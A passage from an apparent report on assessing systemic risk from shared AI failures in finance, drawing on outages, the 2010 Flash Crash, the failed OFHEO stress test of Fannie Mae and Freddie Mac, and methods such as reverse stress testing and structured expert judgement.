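Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations, more than 100 according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, about 19 days after it became unavailable. Customers who used Fable through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait longer.

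Who lost access to which Anthropic models after a US order depended on nationality, the version and the terms of access, so knowing which firms used the models would not have been enough to predict the losses. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dragos and Cisco, two early testers, kept access to a preview version of Mythos, while the EU's cybersecurity agency lost its access. A second American provider may be a weak backup against this kind of loss, because one order could cover both.

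The 19-day length of the interruption is useful to a scenario designer because it depended on negotiations between a company and a government, and engineers could not have shortened it much by themselves. But the disruption it caused is a poor guide. Fable had been available for only three days, so few deployers can have come to rely on it, and Anthropic's older models still worked. A firm that lost a model after a year of building its work around it would have much more to replace.

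Fable also behaved differently when deployers regained access to it. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless requests more often during routine programming. Blocked requests went to an older model, Opus 4.8. A deployer that had tested its software on Fable in June needed to test it again in July.

### The Flash Crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010 US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, below the previous day's close. That September the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint report that traced the fall to an already nervous market and one large automated sale.

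An investment fund had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to a US share index, worth about $4.1 billion in total. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

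This created a loop, which is an example of a second-round effect. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If the traders then pass contracts back and forth until volume reaches 40,000, the program sells 3,600, although no more people want to buy than before. Each program was following its owner's instructions.

The exchange's systems then paused trading in the futures for five seconds, after which prices steadied and began to rise. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from their earlier level, but they did not cancel sales at, for example, 40% below that level.

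The Flash Crash shows that a short pause can break a loop between automated systems if somebody has the power to stop all of them at once. Its numbers don't apply to AI agents that move deposits between banks, because no single exchange could pause those agents. The cause of the crash also took years to settle. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing fake orders that had contributed to the fall, and he later pleaded guilty to related charges.

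### The outages of 11 to 17 November 2026

Seven large organisations had technical failures within one week of November 2026. KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, a story by the Associated Press, gives the dates and what was known about the causes:

- On 11 November a global outage hit Microsoft 365, including email and the AI assistant Copilot. Microsoft blamed a failure during a server upgrade, which it traced to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun to install in the summer.
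- On 13 November a network malfunction at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the US for more than four hours.
- On 16 November a software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase, and United Airlines had a system outage.
- On 17 November an internal update disrupted Apple's services, Marriott's customers had trouble signing in, and an internal network at the National Security Agency (NSA) went down during maintenance.

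The Associated Press reported no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack caused them, and Microsoft said that its outage did not come from AI. The clearest connection to AI was indirect. AI had helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and organisations rushed to fix them. The US director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that the NSA's systems had failed to restart properly after such fixes.

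The Week's *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* cites a newspaper report that experts blamed most of the failures on attempts to fix flaws found by AI. It also cites a columnist who thought the cluster was probably a "lumpy coincidence". The experts' explanation is possible, since several of the failures followed updates and Microsoft did not say what its network fix was for. But software updates caused outages long before AI was used to find flaws, and only the NSA's failure has an official explanation that involves AI.

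Whether the cluster is surprising depends on how common such outages are. If they happen independently, at an average of one a week, a year has about a 2% chance of containing a seven-day period with seven or more. At two a week, the chance is about 50%. The count also depends on news coverage. After Microsoft and the aviation authority had made headlines, reporters had a reason to mention a sign-in problem at a hotel chain, which might have gone unreported in a quieter week. Treating all seven as one AI-related event would greatly overstate the correlation, but the evidence doesn't rule out a link.

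Even the cost of a single outage was uncertain. The Microsoft 365 outage was severe for about 18 hours and its effects lasted about 38, according to Lebanon24's *تعطل مايكروسوفت 365 في أكثر من 70 دولة.. كم بلغت الخسائر؟*. CyberCube expected insured losses below $100 million, partly because companies had other ways to communicate, while another risk firm thought they could reach $700 million.

### How a silent AI error differs

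Suppose a shared model makes many lenders underestimate the same risk. Each lender approves 1,000 loans a month, including 20 it would have refused without the error. If the lenders discover the error after nine months, each has made 180 loans it would otherwise have refused and has 9,000 approvals to check. The table compares this kind of error with the stand-ins.

| | CrowdStrike | AWS and OpenAI outages | Fable and Mythos suspension | Flash Crash | Silent AI error |
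|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Computers crash | Requests fail | Provider announces it | Prices collapse | Answers look normal |
| Speed of detection | Minutes | Minutes | Immediate | Minutes | Possibly months |
| Reversibility | Machines recover, but missed flights don't | Service returns, but lost sales may not | Access returns, with stricter filters | Exchanges cancel only the worst trades | Loans and other past decisions remain |
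| Substitute | Few firms have spare machines ready | Another provider or site, if prepared | Older or rival models | Human traders, or a pause | Often exists, but may share the error |
| Does harm stop when the system is off? | No, crashed machines still need repair | No, being off is the harm | No, being off is the harm | Mostly | Only new errors stop |

Hidden defects also occur outside AI. CrowdStrike's had gone unnoticed for five months and Microsoft's since the summer, but neither is known to have caused an outage until something triggered it. In the lending example, harm builds up while the error stays hidden, so detection time matters far more. Finding CrowdStrike's defect a month before the crash would have prevented all of the damage, whereas catching the lending error a month sooner would prevent only 20 of each lender's 180 bad loans.

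A substitute model can make matters worse if it shares the first model's error, because a deployer that compares the two could become more confident in the wrong answer.

### Which parts of a scenario can these events inform?

Past outages are most useful for showing which organisations an AI failure could affect. The AWS and Cloudflare outages showed which organisations depended on the same services, and a silent error in a shared layer could reach many of them. A designer still has to find out what each organisation uses the layer for. An airline might lose its booking system in a cloud outage but be unaffected by a faulty credit model on the same cloud.

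Past outages can also inform estimates of recovery time, if the designer chooses a comparable outage. The slow final stage of CrowdStrike's recovery is a reasonable guide for a model that runs on each deployer's own devices, where a bad update may need thousands of separate repairs. It is probably too slow for a model on a provider's servers, where the provider can restore the old version for everyone at once. The hours that AWS and OpenAI needed are a better starting point there. For a withdrawal by a government, 19 days is a single observation, so a designer could reasonably test a few days and several months as well.

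These events can't show how often AI failures happen. There are too few of them, and they aren't a fair sample because people remember them for being large or strange.

Past outages also can't be used to estimate how much harm goes undetected, because all of them were obvious when they happened. A designer can get a better estimate of detection time from the deployers' own checks. If borrowers rarely miss a payment in the first six months, a lender that waits for missed payments is unlikely to discover an error in its loan approvals before then, however quickly the CrowdStrike outage was noticed. A lender that has staff re-examine a random sample of approved loans each week might find the error within a month.

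## Why can calibration on past data fail?

A complete record of AI failures would be a fairer sample than a handful of well-known outages, but estimates calibrated on it could still be badly wrong. The record might contain too few shocks that hit many organisations at once, and the danger might have grown since the record began. People also adapt to whatever an assessor measures, and attackers look for what the assessor missed.

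### Three years of data can mean three observations

Suppose a supervisor follows 1,000 firms for three years and sees no AI failures. If failures were independent and each firm had a 0.1% chance of an AI failure in a year, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 firm-years would be only about 5% (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). On that assumption of independence, the supervisor can say with 95% confidence that the true annual chance per firm is no higher than about 0.1%.

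For a shock that hits all the firms together, the same record contains only three observations, one for each year. If the shock has a yearly probability q, the chance of three quiet years is (1 − q)³. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest value that the record cannot rule out:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 63%

Three years without a failure give little reason, on their own, to put the yearly probability of a shared model failing much below nearly two in three, though few people would believe a rate that high. With a yearly probability of 20%, three quiet years would still occur about half the time (0.8³ = 51%).

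| Years without a shared shock | Highest yearly probability that the record can't rule out, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 600 | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The 0.5% row matches the 1-in-200-year standard in insurers' capital rules. Confirming from experience alone that a shared shock is that rare would take about 600 years without one.

Following more firms doesn't narrow the estimate, because they would all experience the same three years. Counting months instead of years doesn't help either, since 36 months without a shock give the same upper limit of 63% a year. Even if the shock occurs in one of the three years, the 95% range for its yearly probability is still 0.8% to 91%.

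Most real groups share only part of their risk, so their records provide more information than this, but still much less than their size suggests. If the correlation between firms' failures is 0.1, the variance formula given earlier implies that 1,000 firms provide about as much information about the average failure rate as ten independent firms. Three years of records are then equivalent to about 30 independent observations of that rate.

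A supervisor could also pool the records of several shared models. Three years without a failure across 20 models amount to 60 model-years, which would lower the upper limit to about 5% a year for each model. This works only if the models are similar enough to have the same chance of failing yet fail independently, and the tests described earlier suggest that leading models often share their errors.

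### The danger changes while the data accumulate

A longer record would contain more shocks, but its early years would describe weaker AI. The evaluator METR tracks the length of software task that the best models can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In March 2025 METR estimated that this length had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. By early 2026 it had revised the figure to about four months for the period since 2023, as the Bank of England recounts in its July 2026 report. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

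These revisions matter because growth compounds. Over two years, task length grows about 11-fold if it doubles every seven months, 64-fold if every four, and about 100-fold if every 3.6. The best models managed tasks of about an hour in March 2025, so the original trend implied about seven hours by November 2026. METR's November figure was up to 27 hours. The comparison is rough because METR used new and harder tasks, but a planner relying on the first estimate would have expected much less capable models.

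Forecasts of hacking ability were also too low. The Bank reports that the newest models the UK's AI Security Institute tested in spring 2026 exceeded the institute's earlier projections for cyber tasks. The longest task in that set would take a person 12 hours. Once models can reliably finish the longest tasks, an assessor can no longer use the set to measure further improvement, and may mistake the test's limit for a slowdown in progress.

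A model that can complete tasks twice as long will not necessarily cause twice as many breaches, and the danger may even fall if AI helps firms remove old flaws from their software. But if the danger rises, an average of past years will lag behind it. Suppose the yearly chance of a shared cyber event rises over five years from 1% to 2%, 4%, 8% and then 16%. The average is 6.2%, but if the pattern continues, the chance in the following year is 32%. Adding data from the five years before that, when the chance was half a percent or less, makes the estimate worse by cutting the average to 3.2%.

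An assessor who fits a trend instead of taking an average can still be wrong, because the trend itself can change. The trend METR fitted changed twice in less than two years.

### The same fault can cost far more than it used to

Losses also depend on how many firms use a model and what they let it do. Suppose a fault in a shared model once affected 200 firms that used it to draft letters, which staff then checked. Each firm lost £50,000, for a total of £10 million. Three years later, 600 firms use the model's successor, which also makes payments by itself. The same fault is no more likely than before, but it would now cost each firm £500,000, for a total of £300 million.

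An assessor who adjusts the old loss only for the number of users would expect £30 million, a tenth of the true figure. The rest of the increase comes from the model's greater authority. Insurers have a similar problem with hurricanes. They adjust the losses from old storms for the buildings that now stand in the same places, which they can count. A similar adjustment for AI would require somebody to track which systems can move money, change records or approve decisions without a person's consent.

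Existing loss data probably come from the safer uses of AI. Few of the UK financial firms surveyed in 2026 had given any agent broad autonomy, so nearly all their experience comes from systems that a person or a fixed limit can stop.

### Calm periods hide how closely firms are linked

In the simulated fleet described earlier, Nagaraj and Lee set the strength with which agents copy one another at 0.1 in calm periods and 0.6 in the 3% of periods that are stressed. If each period is a month and stress arrives at random, about a third of all three-year records contain no stressed month (0.97³⁶ ≈ 33%). An assessor with one of those records could measure the copying strength in calm periods very precisely but would have no data on how much it rises under stress. Real stress tends to come in long spells separated by long gaps, which makes an entirely calm record even more likely.

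The Gaussian copula is the best-known example of this problem in finance. This formula combines the default risks of many separate loans into the risk that many default together, and the one-factor model described earlier is its simplest form. From about 2000, banks and rating agencies used the copula to value securities backed by pools of loans. The safest of these securities lost money only if a large share of the pool defaulted, so their value depended heavily on the correlation between loans.

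A security might lose money only if more than 20% of the loans in a large pool default, when each loan has a 5% chance of defaulting. In the one-factor model, the chance of a loss is about 0.4% with a correlation of 0.1 and about 4.3% with a correlation of 0.3. That is more than ten times as high, even though each loan's chance of defaulting is still 5%.

Users often estimated the correlation from recent market prices or from a few years of defaults, when American house prices had been rising almost everywhere. When prices fell across the country, borrowers in different states defaulted together. A higher correlation would have made the estimates more cautious but would not have corrected the weak tail dependence that the formula shares with the one-factor model.

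### Measuring a risk changes how people behave

Firms, unlike hurricanes, change their behaviour in response to how others measure their risk. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a pattern found in data from one policy may disappear under another because people adjust to the new rules, an argument now called the Lucas critique.

Suppose an insurer finds that firms with a second AI provider lose £100,000 in a typical outage, while firms without one lose £300,000. It offers a discount to every client that has a second provider. The 200 clients that already had one keep their tested backups. Another 600 sign a cheap contract to get the discount but never check that the backup works, so they still lose £300,000. The average loss among clients with a second provider is now

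(200 × £100,000 + 600 × £300,000) / 800 = £250,000.

The insurer's data were accurate, but having a second provider stopped being a sign of a careful firm once the insurer began to pay for one.

Risk measures can also make people act alike. The economists Jón Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin use the term "endogenous risk" for danger that market participants create by reacting to one another. Suppose ten banks each hold £400 million of the same bonds, the most their risk models allow. If the bonds' measured volatility doubles, every bank has to halve its holding, and together they sell £2 billion. The sales move prices further and raise measured volatility again. A model calibrated on data from before the banks adopted this rule would miss this effect. The same could happen if many deployers programmed their systems to switch to a backup provider at the same error rate.

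### Attackers choose when to strike

Calibrating on past accidents can understate the harm from attacks, because an attacker can choose the worst day. Suppose a shared payment service has four accidental outages a year, and one day in 20 is a peak day, such as a payday. An outage would then hit a peak day about once in five years (4 × 1/20 = 0.2 a year). An attacker who can cause four outages a year might time them all for peak days. An assessor who calibrated on the accidents would get the number of outages right but understate the number on peak days by a factor of 20.

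The Bank's July report also says that geopolitical tension raises the risk of cyber attacks, which could coincide with other stresses and make them worse. An assessor who multiplies the chance of an attack by the chance of a market crisis assumes the two are unrelated. That assumption would be wrong if a hostile state waited for a crisis to attack, or if the same conflict led to both.

Attackers also respond to defences. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, an attacker with a fixed amount of effort puts more of it into irreversible harm when detection improves. The number of recorded successful attacks could then fall while the worst kind became more likely.

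Real attackers have less freedom than these examples suggest. A criminal who finds a new software flaw may have to use it before somebody fixes it. Past attacks can still show which methods criminals prefer and how much preparation they need, but the timing of those attacks is a poor guide to what a patient attacker could do.

### How Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed their stress test

A stress test that US regulators used in the years before the 2008 financial crisis had several of these problems. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies created by the US government, buy mortgages from lenders or guarantee them. By June 2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgages.

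A 1992 law required the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), which regulated Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, to test every quarter whether each company had enough capital to survive ten years of severe stress. OFHEO spent almost a decade designing the test. In 2002 three economists, including the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz, concluded in a paper published by Fannie Mae that the companies' risk of insolvency was "effectively zero" if they met the standard.

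Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac both reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters it applied, the last ending in June 2008. On 6 September 2008 the US government took control of both because it judged them insolvent. They eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three-quarters of the companies' business. The test worked in three steps:

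1. A statistical model estimated each loan's chance of default from features such as its age and its size relative to the home's value.
2. OFHEO applied the model to the loans the companies held that quarter, assuming that house prices followed the path they had taken in one group of southern states from 1984 to 1993.
3. It added up ten years of losses and income to find how much capital the companies needed.

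OFHEO had estimated the model from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it. Frame and colleagues gave the model the actual house prices and interest rates, so any remaining error would come from the model, not the scenario. It still predicted that about 0.5% of loans would default within two years. The actual rate was about 2% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008.

The relationship between borrowing and default had changed. In data from before 2000, a borrower whose loan covered more than 90% of the home's value was about four times as likely to default as one whose loan covered less than 60%. By the end of 2008, the ratio estimated from recent data was 16. Re-estimating the model every quarter from the previous seven years of data would have roughly halved its forecast errors after 2006.

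The next table shows what different versions of the model would have implied for these mortgages under OFHEO's own scenario. The legal minimum was $0.45 of capital for every $100 of guaranteed mortgages.

| Version of the model | Estimated loss per $100 of mortgages when the government took over | When the estimate first exceeded the legal minimum |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | $0.51 | Third quarter of 2008 |
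| Updated every quarter | $1.70 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Updated, with more data on borrowers and local conditions | $3.70 | Near the end of 2007 |

The scenario was also too mild. It assumed that house prices would fall by 11% from their peak, but they fell by almost 18%. Worse, it assumed that prices would rise by 2% over the first ten quarters, when new loans become increasingly likely to default. With the true path of prices and the best version of the model, the test would have shown a shortfall in the third quarter of 2006, two years before the collapse. But nobody in 2006 knew that path, and Frame and colleagues don't treat the milder scenario as proof that the test was badly designed. A test severe enough to rule out every failure might cost more than it was worth.

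The researchers also criticise the test for covering only loans that the companies already held, as if the companies would stop doing business that day, and this criticism is harder to answer. More than half of the companies' mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test run in 2005 could not have included them. Even the improved version implied that the companies could have survived the same housing crash two years earlier with no capital, which the researchers find implausible. Congress's auditors had advised OFHEO in 2002 to leave out future loans because any assumption about them would be speculative. But leaving them out meant assuming there would be none, which was certainly wrong.

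OFHEO had reasons not to change the test. The law required it to publish enough detail for anyone to run the calculation, and every material change needed a formal public process. It also depended on Congress for its yearly budget, and the companies had powerful allies there.

Publishing the test's model also let Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac calculate in advance how much capital each loan would require, so the test became an exercise in compliance. Frame and colleagues argue that this gave the companies less reason to invest in their own risk management and allowed them to take risks that the model missed, but they don't measure how much of this happened. In their data, the companies' lending standards slipped only modestly, so the outdated model and the fall in house prices probably explain more of the failure than deliberate gaming does.

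An AI stress test could easily repeat the assumption about new business. A supervisor might ask banks to calculate their losses from the AI systems they run today, then rely on the results for three years while the banks give AI agents control over payments.

### Other stress tests before the crisis

OFHEO was not unusual. Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2012), in *Stress-testing macro stress testing*, reviewed stress tests of whole financial systems and knew of none from before the crisis that had identified the growing weaknesses. On 19 August 2008, weeks before Iceland's banking crisis began, the International Monetary Fund wrote of the country that "stress tests suggest that the system is resilient".

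A stress test that repeats the worst shock on record can still underestimate the next crisis. Alfaro and Drehmann (2009), in *Macro stress tests and crises*, checked this approach against 43 banking crises in 30 countries. For each crisis, they fitted a simple model of economic growth to the data available beforehand, then simulated a repeat of the worst shock in that data. The simulated slump was milder than the real one in 67% of the crises, including all 11 that began in 2007 or 2008.

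The method did worst after several years of strong growth, when it was most needed. The scenario was too mild in 83% of those cases, compared with 36% after weak growth. The model was very simple and left out the damage that failing banks do to the economy, so a better model might have come closer. A longer history could also help, but Alfaro and Drehmann point out that using one means assuming the economy has not changed in the meantime.

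Borio and colleagues describe a paradox in which a financial system looks strongest when it is most fragile, because credit grows quickly, asset prices rise and volatility is low just when people are taking the most risk. Testers' experience also limits the scenarios they can propose. Before the crisis, the gap between two interest rates that banks watch closely had usually been 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points. It later rose above three points, which few people would have taken seriously as a scenario in 2006.

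New products are even harder to calibrate because they have no history of their own. Borio and colleagues tested a method, common before the crisis, that treated securities backed by pools of loans like company bonds with the same credit rating. They assumed the highest default rates recorded for such bonds and price falls three times as large as those in the worst year since 1990. For every rating except the highest, the real losses were still worse. An assessor who uses ordinary software outages as stand-ins for AI failures also risks underestimating the losses, even after making the outages several times more severe.

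### What can US shareholdings tell us about AI trading?

The same questions apply to one of the few attempts to calibrate AI risk on market data. Meng and Chen (2026) estimate in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* that investors' use of AI makes extreme market losses 18–54% larger. They draw on 99.5 million shareholdings that 10,957 investment managers reported to US regulators between 2013 and 2024.

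Their model describes a loop. AI systems with similar errors sell the same shares, and the price falls. The lower price damages the company itself, for example by making it harder to borrow. The AI systems then learn from the new prices and sell again. If each round causes a fraction r of the loss in the round before, the total is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

times the original loss. This is the formula for reactions used earlier, with r in place of λ.

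| r | Total loss as a multiple of the original | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.18 | 18% |
| 0.35 | 1.54 | 54% |
| 0.60 | 2.50 | 150% |
| 0.90 | 10.00 | 900% |

Meng and Chen's range for r is 0.15 to 0.35. If the true value were 0.6, extreme losses would be 2.5 times as large as they would be without the loop. The formula becomes more sensitive as r rises, so the same error in r changes the result much more at 0.6 than at 0.15.

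They calculate r as φρβ/λ′. In this formula φ is the share of investors that use AI, ρ is how far AI systems share the same errors, β is how strongly a wrong price affects the company's real value, and λ′ is how far an order moves the price. Each input brings its own uncertainty:

- Meng and Chen infer that φ is about 0.70 from the trend toward similar portfolios, not from a count of AI users. In their own simulation, which began with 10% of investors using AI, the share settled at about 0.41. Using that value and leaving everything else unchanged would reduce the extra loss to about 10–25%.
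- They estimate ρ at 0.60 because the returns of pairs of AI investors differed from each other 36% less than those of other pairs. This assumes that AI and human investors' individual errors are equally large. If AI investors simply made smaller individual errors, the same gap could appear with no shared error at all.
- They estimate β at 0.28 from how slowly gaps close between share prices and values based on analysts' forecasts. Meng and Chen acknowledge that investors who learn gradually would produce the same pattern, and that this is their least directly identified number.
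- The main text gives no estimate for λ′. The other three inputs multiply to about 0.12, so the published range for r requires λ′ to lie between about 0.34 and 0.78.

Modest errors in these inputs compound. From the top of the range, raising φ, ρ and β by 20% each increases r from 0.35 to about 0.60 and the extra loss from 54% to about 150%.

Meng and Chen argue that AI adoption makes markets more fragile because it lowers λ′, which they describe as a loss of market depth. But by their own definition, a lower λ′ means that each order moves the price less, as in a deeper market. That should weaken a spiral of selling, but in their formula it makes the spiral stronger. Their claim that the danger accelerates as more investors adopt AI relies on this step.

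The holdings data do show that portfolios became more alike. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between two managers' portfolios rose from 0.089 before late 2016 to 0.100 from then to the end of 2022. The rise is statistically clear, but AI is only one possible cause. Index investing and the weight of a few giant technology companies also grew in those years.

Meng and Chen try to isolate the effect of AI by predicting each manager's use of it from the shares that manager held before 2016 and how similar other managers' portfolios had become. But anything else that made portfolios more alike would affect this prediction too. They ran several checks that make other explanations less likely, and they describe the result as suggestive evidence of cause and effect.

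The 99.5 million holdings provide little data on crashes, because the similarity trend has only 38 quarterly observations and covers one major market shock, the start of the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020. Similarity rose to 0.131 that year, which fits the idea that investors herd under stress. But one crisis can't show how much of the herding came from AI, and quarterly holdings can't show who sold first within a day. The paper also presents minute-by-minute measures of past crashes, but Meng and Chen generated these from their model, so the measures can't be evidence for it.

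Most importantly, the data predate large-scale trading by autonomous AI agents. Even in July 2026, the Bank of England's evidence suggested that trading firms used more autonomous AI mainly for research, coding and surveillance. The holdings therefore describe funds in which people made most of the final decisions, perhaps with help from machine learning. They can provide a baseline for spotting later changes, and a simulation of today's market should roughly reproduce them. But they can't establish r for a market of AI agents, or even its minimum or maximum. Agents built on one model might react to one another more strongly than human managers do, which would raise r. They might also make different choices from one another, as copies of one model did in the fund-run experiment described earlier, which could lower r.

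Nagaraj and Lee describe calibration to real deployments and markets as the "central open problem" that their own models leave unsolved.

### Why assessors should still use past data

Without historical data, people can choose whatever numbers suit them. A company that sells protection might describe a six-month failure, and a provider might describe one that lasts ten minutes. With data, both have to justify how far their estimates depart from past failures. For instance, anyone who assumes that thousands of deployers could repair a faulty model on their own devices within an hour should be able to explain why that would be so much faster than the recovery from the CrowdStrike update.

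Borio and colleagues criticise stress tests but defend them on similar grounds. They argue that building a test forces people to explain how a shock would cause losses and shows which data are missing. They also think tests work better once a crisis has begun, because the weak points are then visible and people take severe scenarios seriously.

Some past failures also came from using too little data. OFHEO could have halved its model's later errors by updating it with loans that were already on the books. The updated model's warning would still have come late, but it would have given three quarters' notice.

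Past data is a better guide to recovery times than to the frequency of AI failures or the correlation between them. Frequency and correlation depend on things that are changing quickly, such as what models can do and how many firms share them. Recovery times depend more on staff, equipment and procedures, which change slowly. If a bank's reviewers could each check 80 payments a day last year, they can probably check about 80 a day next year, whatever caused the backlog.

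Recovery times from isolated failures can underestimate how long recovery takes when many firms fail together. Suppose ten specialist teams can each restore one firm a day. A firm that fails alone will record a recovery time of one day. If 1,000 firms fail on the same morning, the last of them will take 100 days to recover.

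## What can assessors use where history runs out?

Assessors can learn a good deal about a shared AI failure that has never happened from information such as how long a bank takes to rebuild a system, what experts expect, or how 40 deployers' systems respond to the same faulty model. This information rarely gives a reliable yearly probability, but many decisions don't need one.

### Working back from an unacceptable outcome

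A reverse stress test begins with the harm. Suppose a supervisor wants to know what could stop payments for two days at banks that hold at least half of a country's current accounts. Five large banks, A to E, hold 22%, 18%, 14%, 12% and 9% of accounts, and small banks hold the rest. The supervisor first lists what the large banks share.

| Shared component | Banks that need it for payments | Share of accounts |
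|---|---|---|
| Fraud model | A, B and D | 52% |
| Cloud service | A, C and E | 45% |
| Login service | B and C | 32% |

Only the fraud model can cause the outcome by itself. The cloud and login services could cause it together, because they would stop A, B, C and E, which hold 63% of accounts.

The next step is to estimate how long each bank would be down. If the fraud model blocks every payment, staff notice within minutes, but they still have to find the cause and agree to bypass the model. Starting the old screening rules takes another 12 hours. A bank is therefore down for two days only if detection and diagnosis take more than 36 hours or its old rules no longer work. This has to be true of each of A, B and D. If D alone could switch to its old rules within a day, the affected share would fall to 40%.

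Assessors can leave probabilities until they know which failures could combine. If the cloud and login services each fail independently once in 50 years, they fail in the same year about once in 2,500 years, and on the same days far less often. But if the login service runs on that cloud, a cloud failure stops both, so they fail together once in 50 years. A supervisor can see from this that it is worth asking where the login service runs, even without trusting either number.

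Engineers call this kind of reasoning fault tree analysis. Analysts start from an undesired outcome and look for every combination of causes that could produce it (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, 2025). In practice, they find only combinations of causes that someone has listed. Modellers can add a "leak" term to allow for unlisted causes, but Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity.

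The choice of threshold can also mislead. With D's fallback in place, the test shows no single component that can cause the outcome, yet 40% of accounts could still be without payments for two days. The supervisor should repeat the exercise with lower thresholds, such as a quarter of accounts or one day.

### Recovery standards that ignore the cause

A bank can prepare to restore a service without knowing what will stop it. It chooses an important service, sets an impact tolerance for it, and measures how long each step of recovery takes. If recovery takes too long, the bank shortens it to fit within the tolerance. The Bank of England says its Financial Policy Committee set its own tolerance for payments in 2021 and revised it in 2023.

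Suppose a bank must complete its most urgent payments by the end of the day but can no longer trust its payment system. Setting up a clean, isolated environment takes 6 hours, reinstalling the software takes 30, and reloading and checking the data takes 18. Together these steps take 54 hours, so a rebuild would miss the deadline even if nothing went wrong. A simpler stand-in system might start within 3 hours and handle 15% of normal traffic, enough for wages and the largest payments between banks. That would keep the bank within its tolerance for urgent payments while staff rebuild the main system.

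The Bank of England raised these two arrangements as options in July. It also asked whether the industry should share more of the recovery work. Sharing it would help with the shortage of specialists when many firms fail together, a problem that a bank never encounters when it rehearses alone.

Rebuilding a system from a saved copy works best when the failure is obvious and the old system was sound. If a bank's AI model went wrong in March and the bank keeps copies for only 30 days, a rebuild in June restores the faulty version. The rebuild also doesn't undo any bad loans the bank made in the meantime. A deployer that reaches a model through a provider's interface may have no copy to restore. A recovery standard for AI therefore needs a limit on wrong answers as well as downtime, and a fallback that doesn't use the suspect model. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (Blier-Wong,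 2026) gives the example of an insurer that keeps a simpler loss model, built only on its ordinary policy records, in case the AI model that reads its documents and images fails.

### Decisions that hold across a range of assumptions

When nobody can defend a single estimate, an assessor can try many and look for a decision that gives tolerable results under all of them. Suppose a fault in a shared model would cost a bank £60 million. A second AI provider costs £1 million a year and cuts the loss to £10 million, unless its model has the same fault, in which case the loss stays at £60 million. Keeping the old screening rules costs £1.5 million a year and cuts the loss to £20 million whether or not the models share the fault. The table gives the average yearly cost, including losses, in millions of pounds.

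| | Fault once in 100 years | Once in 20 years | Once in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.6 | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| Second provider without the fault | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Second provider with the same fault | 1.6 | 4.0 | 13.0 |
| Old rules | 1.7 | 2.5 | 5.5 |

A cautious bank would keep the old rules. They are the best choice in only two of the six possible cases, but they never cost more than £2.5 million a year above the best choice. The second provider can cost £7.5 million more than the best choice, and having no protection can cost £9 million more.

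The bank can also work out how likely the fault must be for the rules to pay for themselves. If f is its yearly probability, the rules are cheaper than no protection when

1.5 + 20f < 60f, or f > 3.75%.

That is about once in 27 years. The rules are worthwhile whether the fault occurs once in five years or once in 20, so the bank doesn't have to choose between those estimates. It only has to ask whether it can be confident that the fault is rarer than once in 27 years, and a few years without the fault can't justify that confidence.

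Nagaraj and Lee use a more formal version of this idea. An imaginary opponent may change the assessor's probabilities to make the outcome worse, but pays a penalty for moving them far from the original estimate. For a loss L, the worst the opponent can achieve is

(1/γ) × ln E[e^(γL)],

where E is the average under the original probabilities and a larger γ means a smaller penalty. Take a 1% chance of losing £100 million, with γ = 0.02 per £1 million. The ordinary average is £1 million, but the formula gives £3.1 million, because the opponent raises the chance of the loss to about 7%. If a payment limit caps the loss at £20 million, the ordinary average falls by 80% and the robust figure by 92%. Caps matter more when the probabilities are in doubt, and in Nagaraj and Lee's continuous-time model the worst case is finite only if prevention limits the largest losses.

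The assessor cannot determine γ or the range in the table from data. If the range is too narrow, it may exclude the true value. If it is wide enough to include a fault every year, almost any protection looks worth buying.

### How structured expert judgement works

Experts can supply numbers that records can't, but in an ordinary meeting the most senior or confident person may sway everyone else. Murray and colleagues use the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) to limit this:

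1. Each expert makes estimates alone.
2. The group discusses the differences.
3. Each expert revises the estimates.
4. The organiser combines the second set.

For each quantity, an expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their percentage confidence that the true value lies within the range. Asking for these separately reduces overconfidence.

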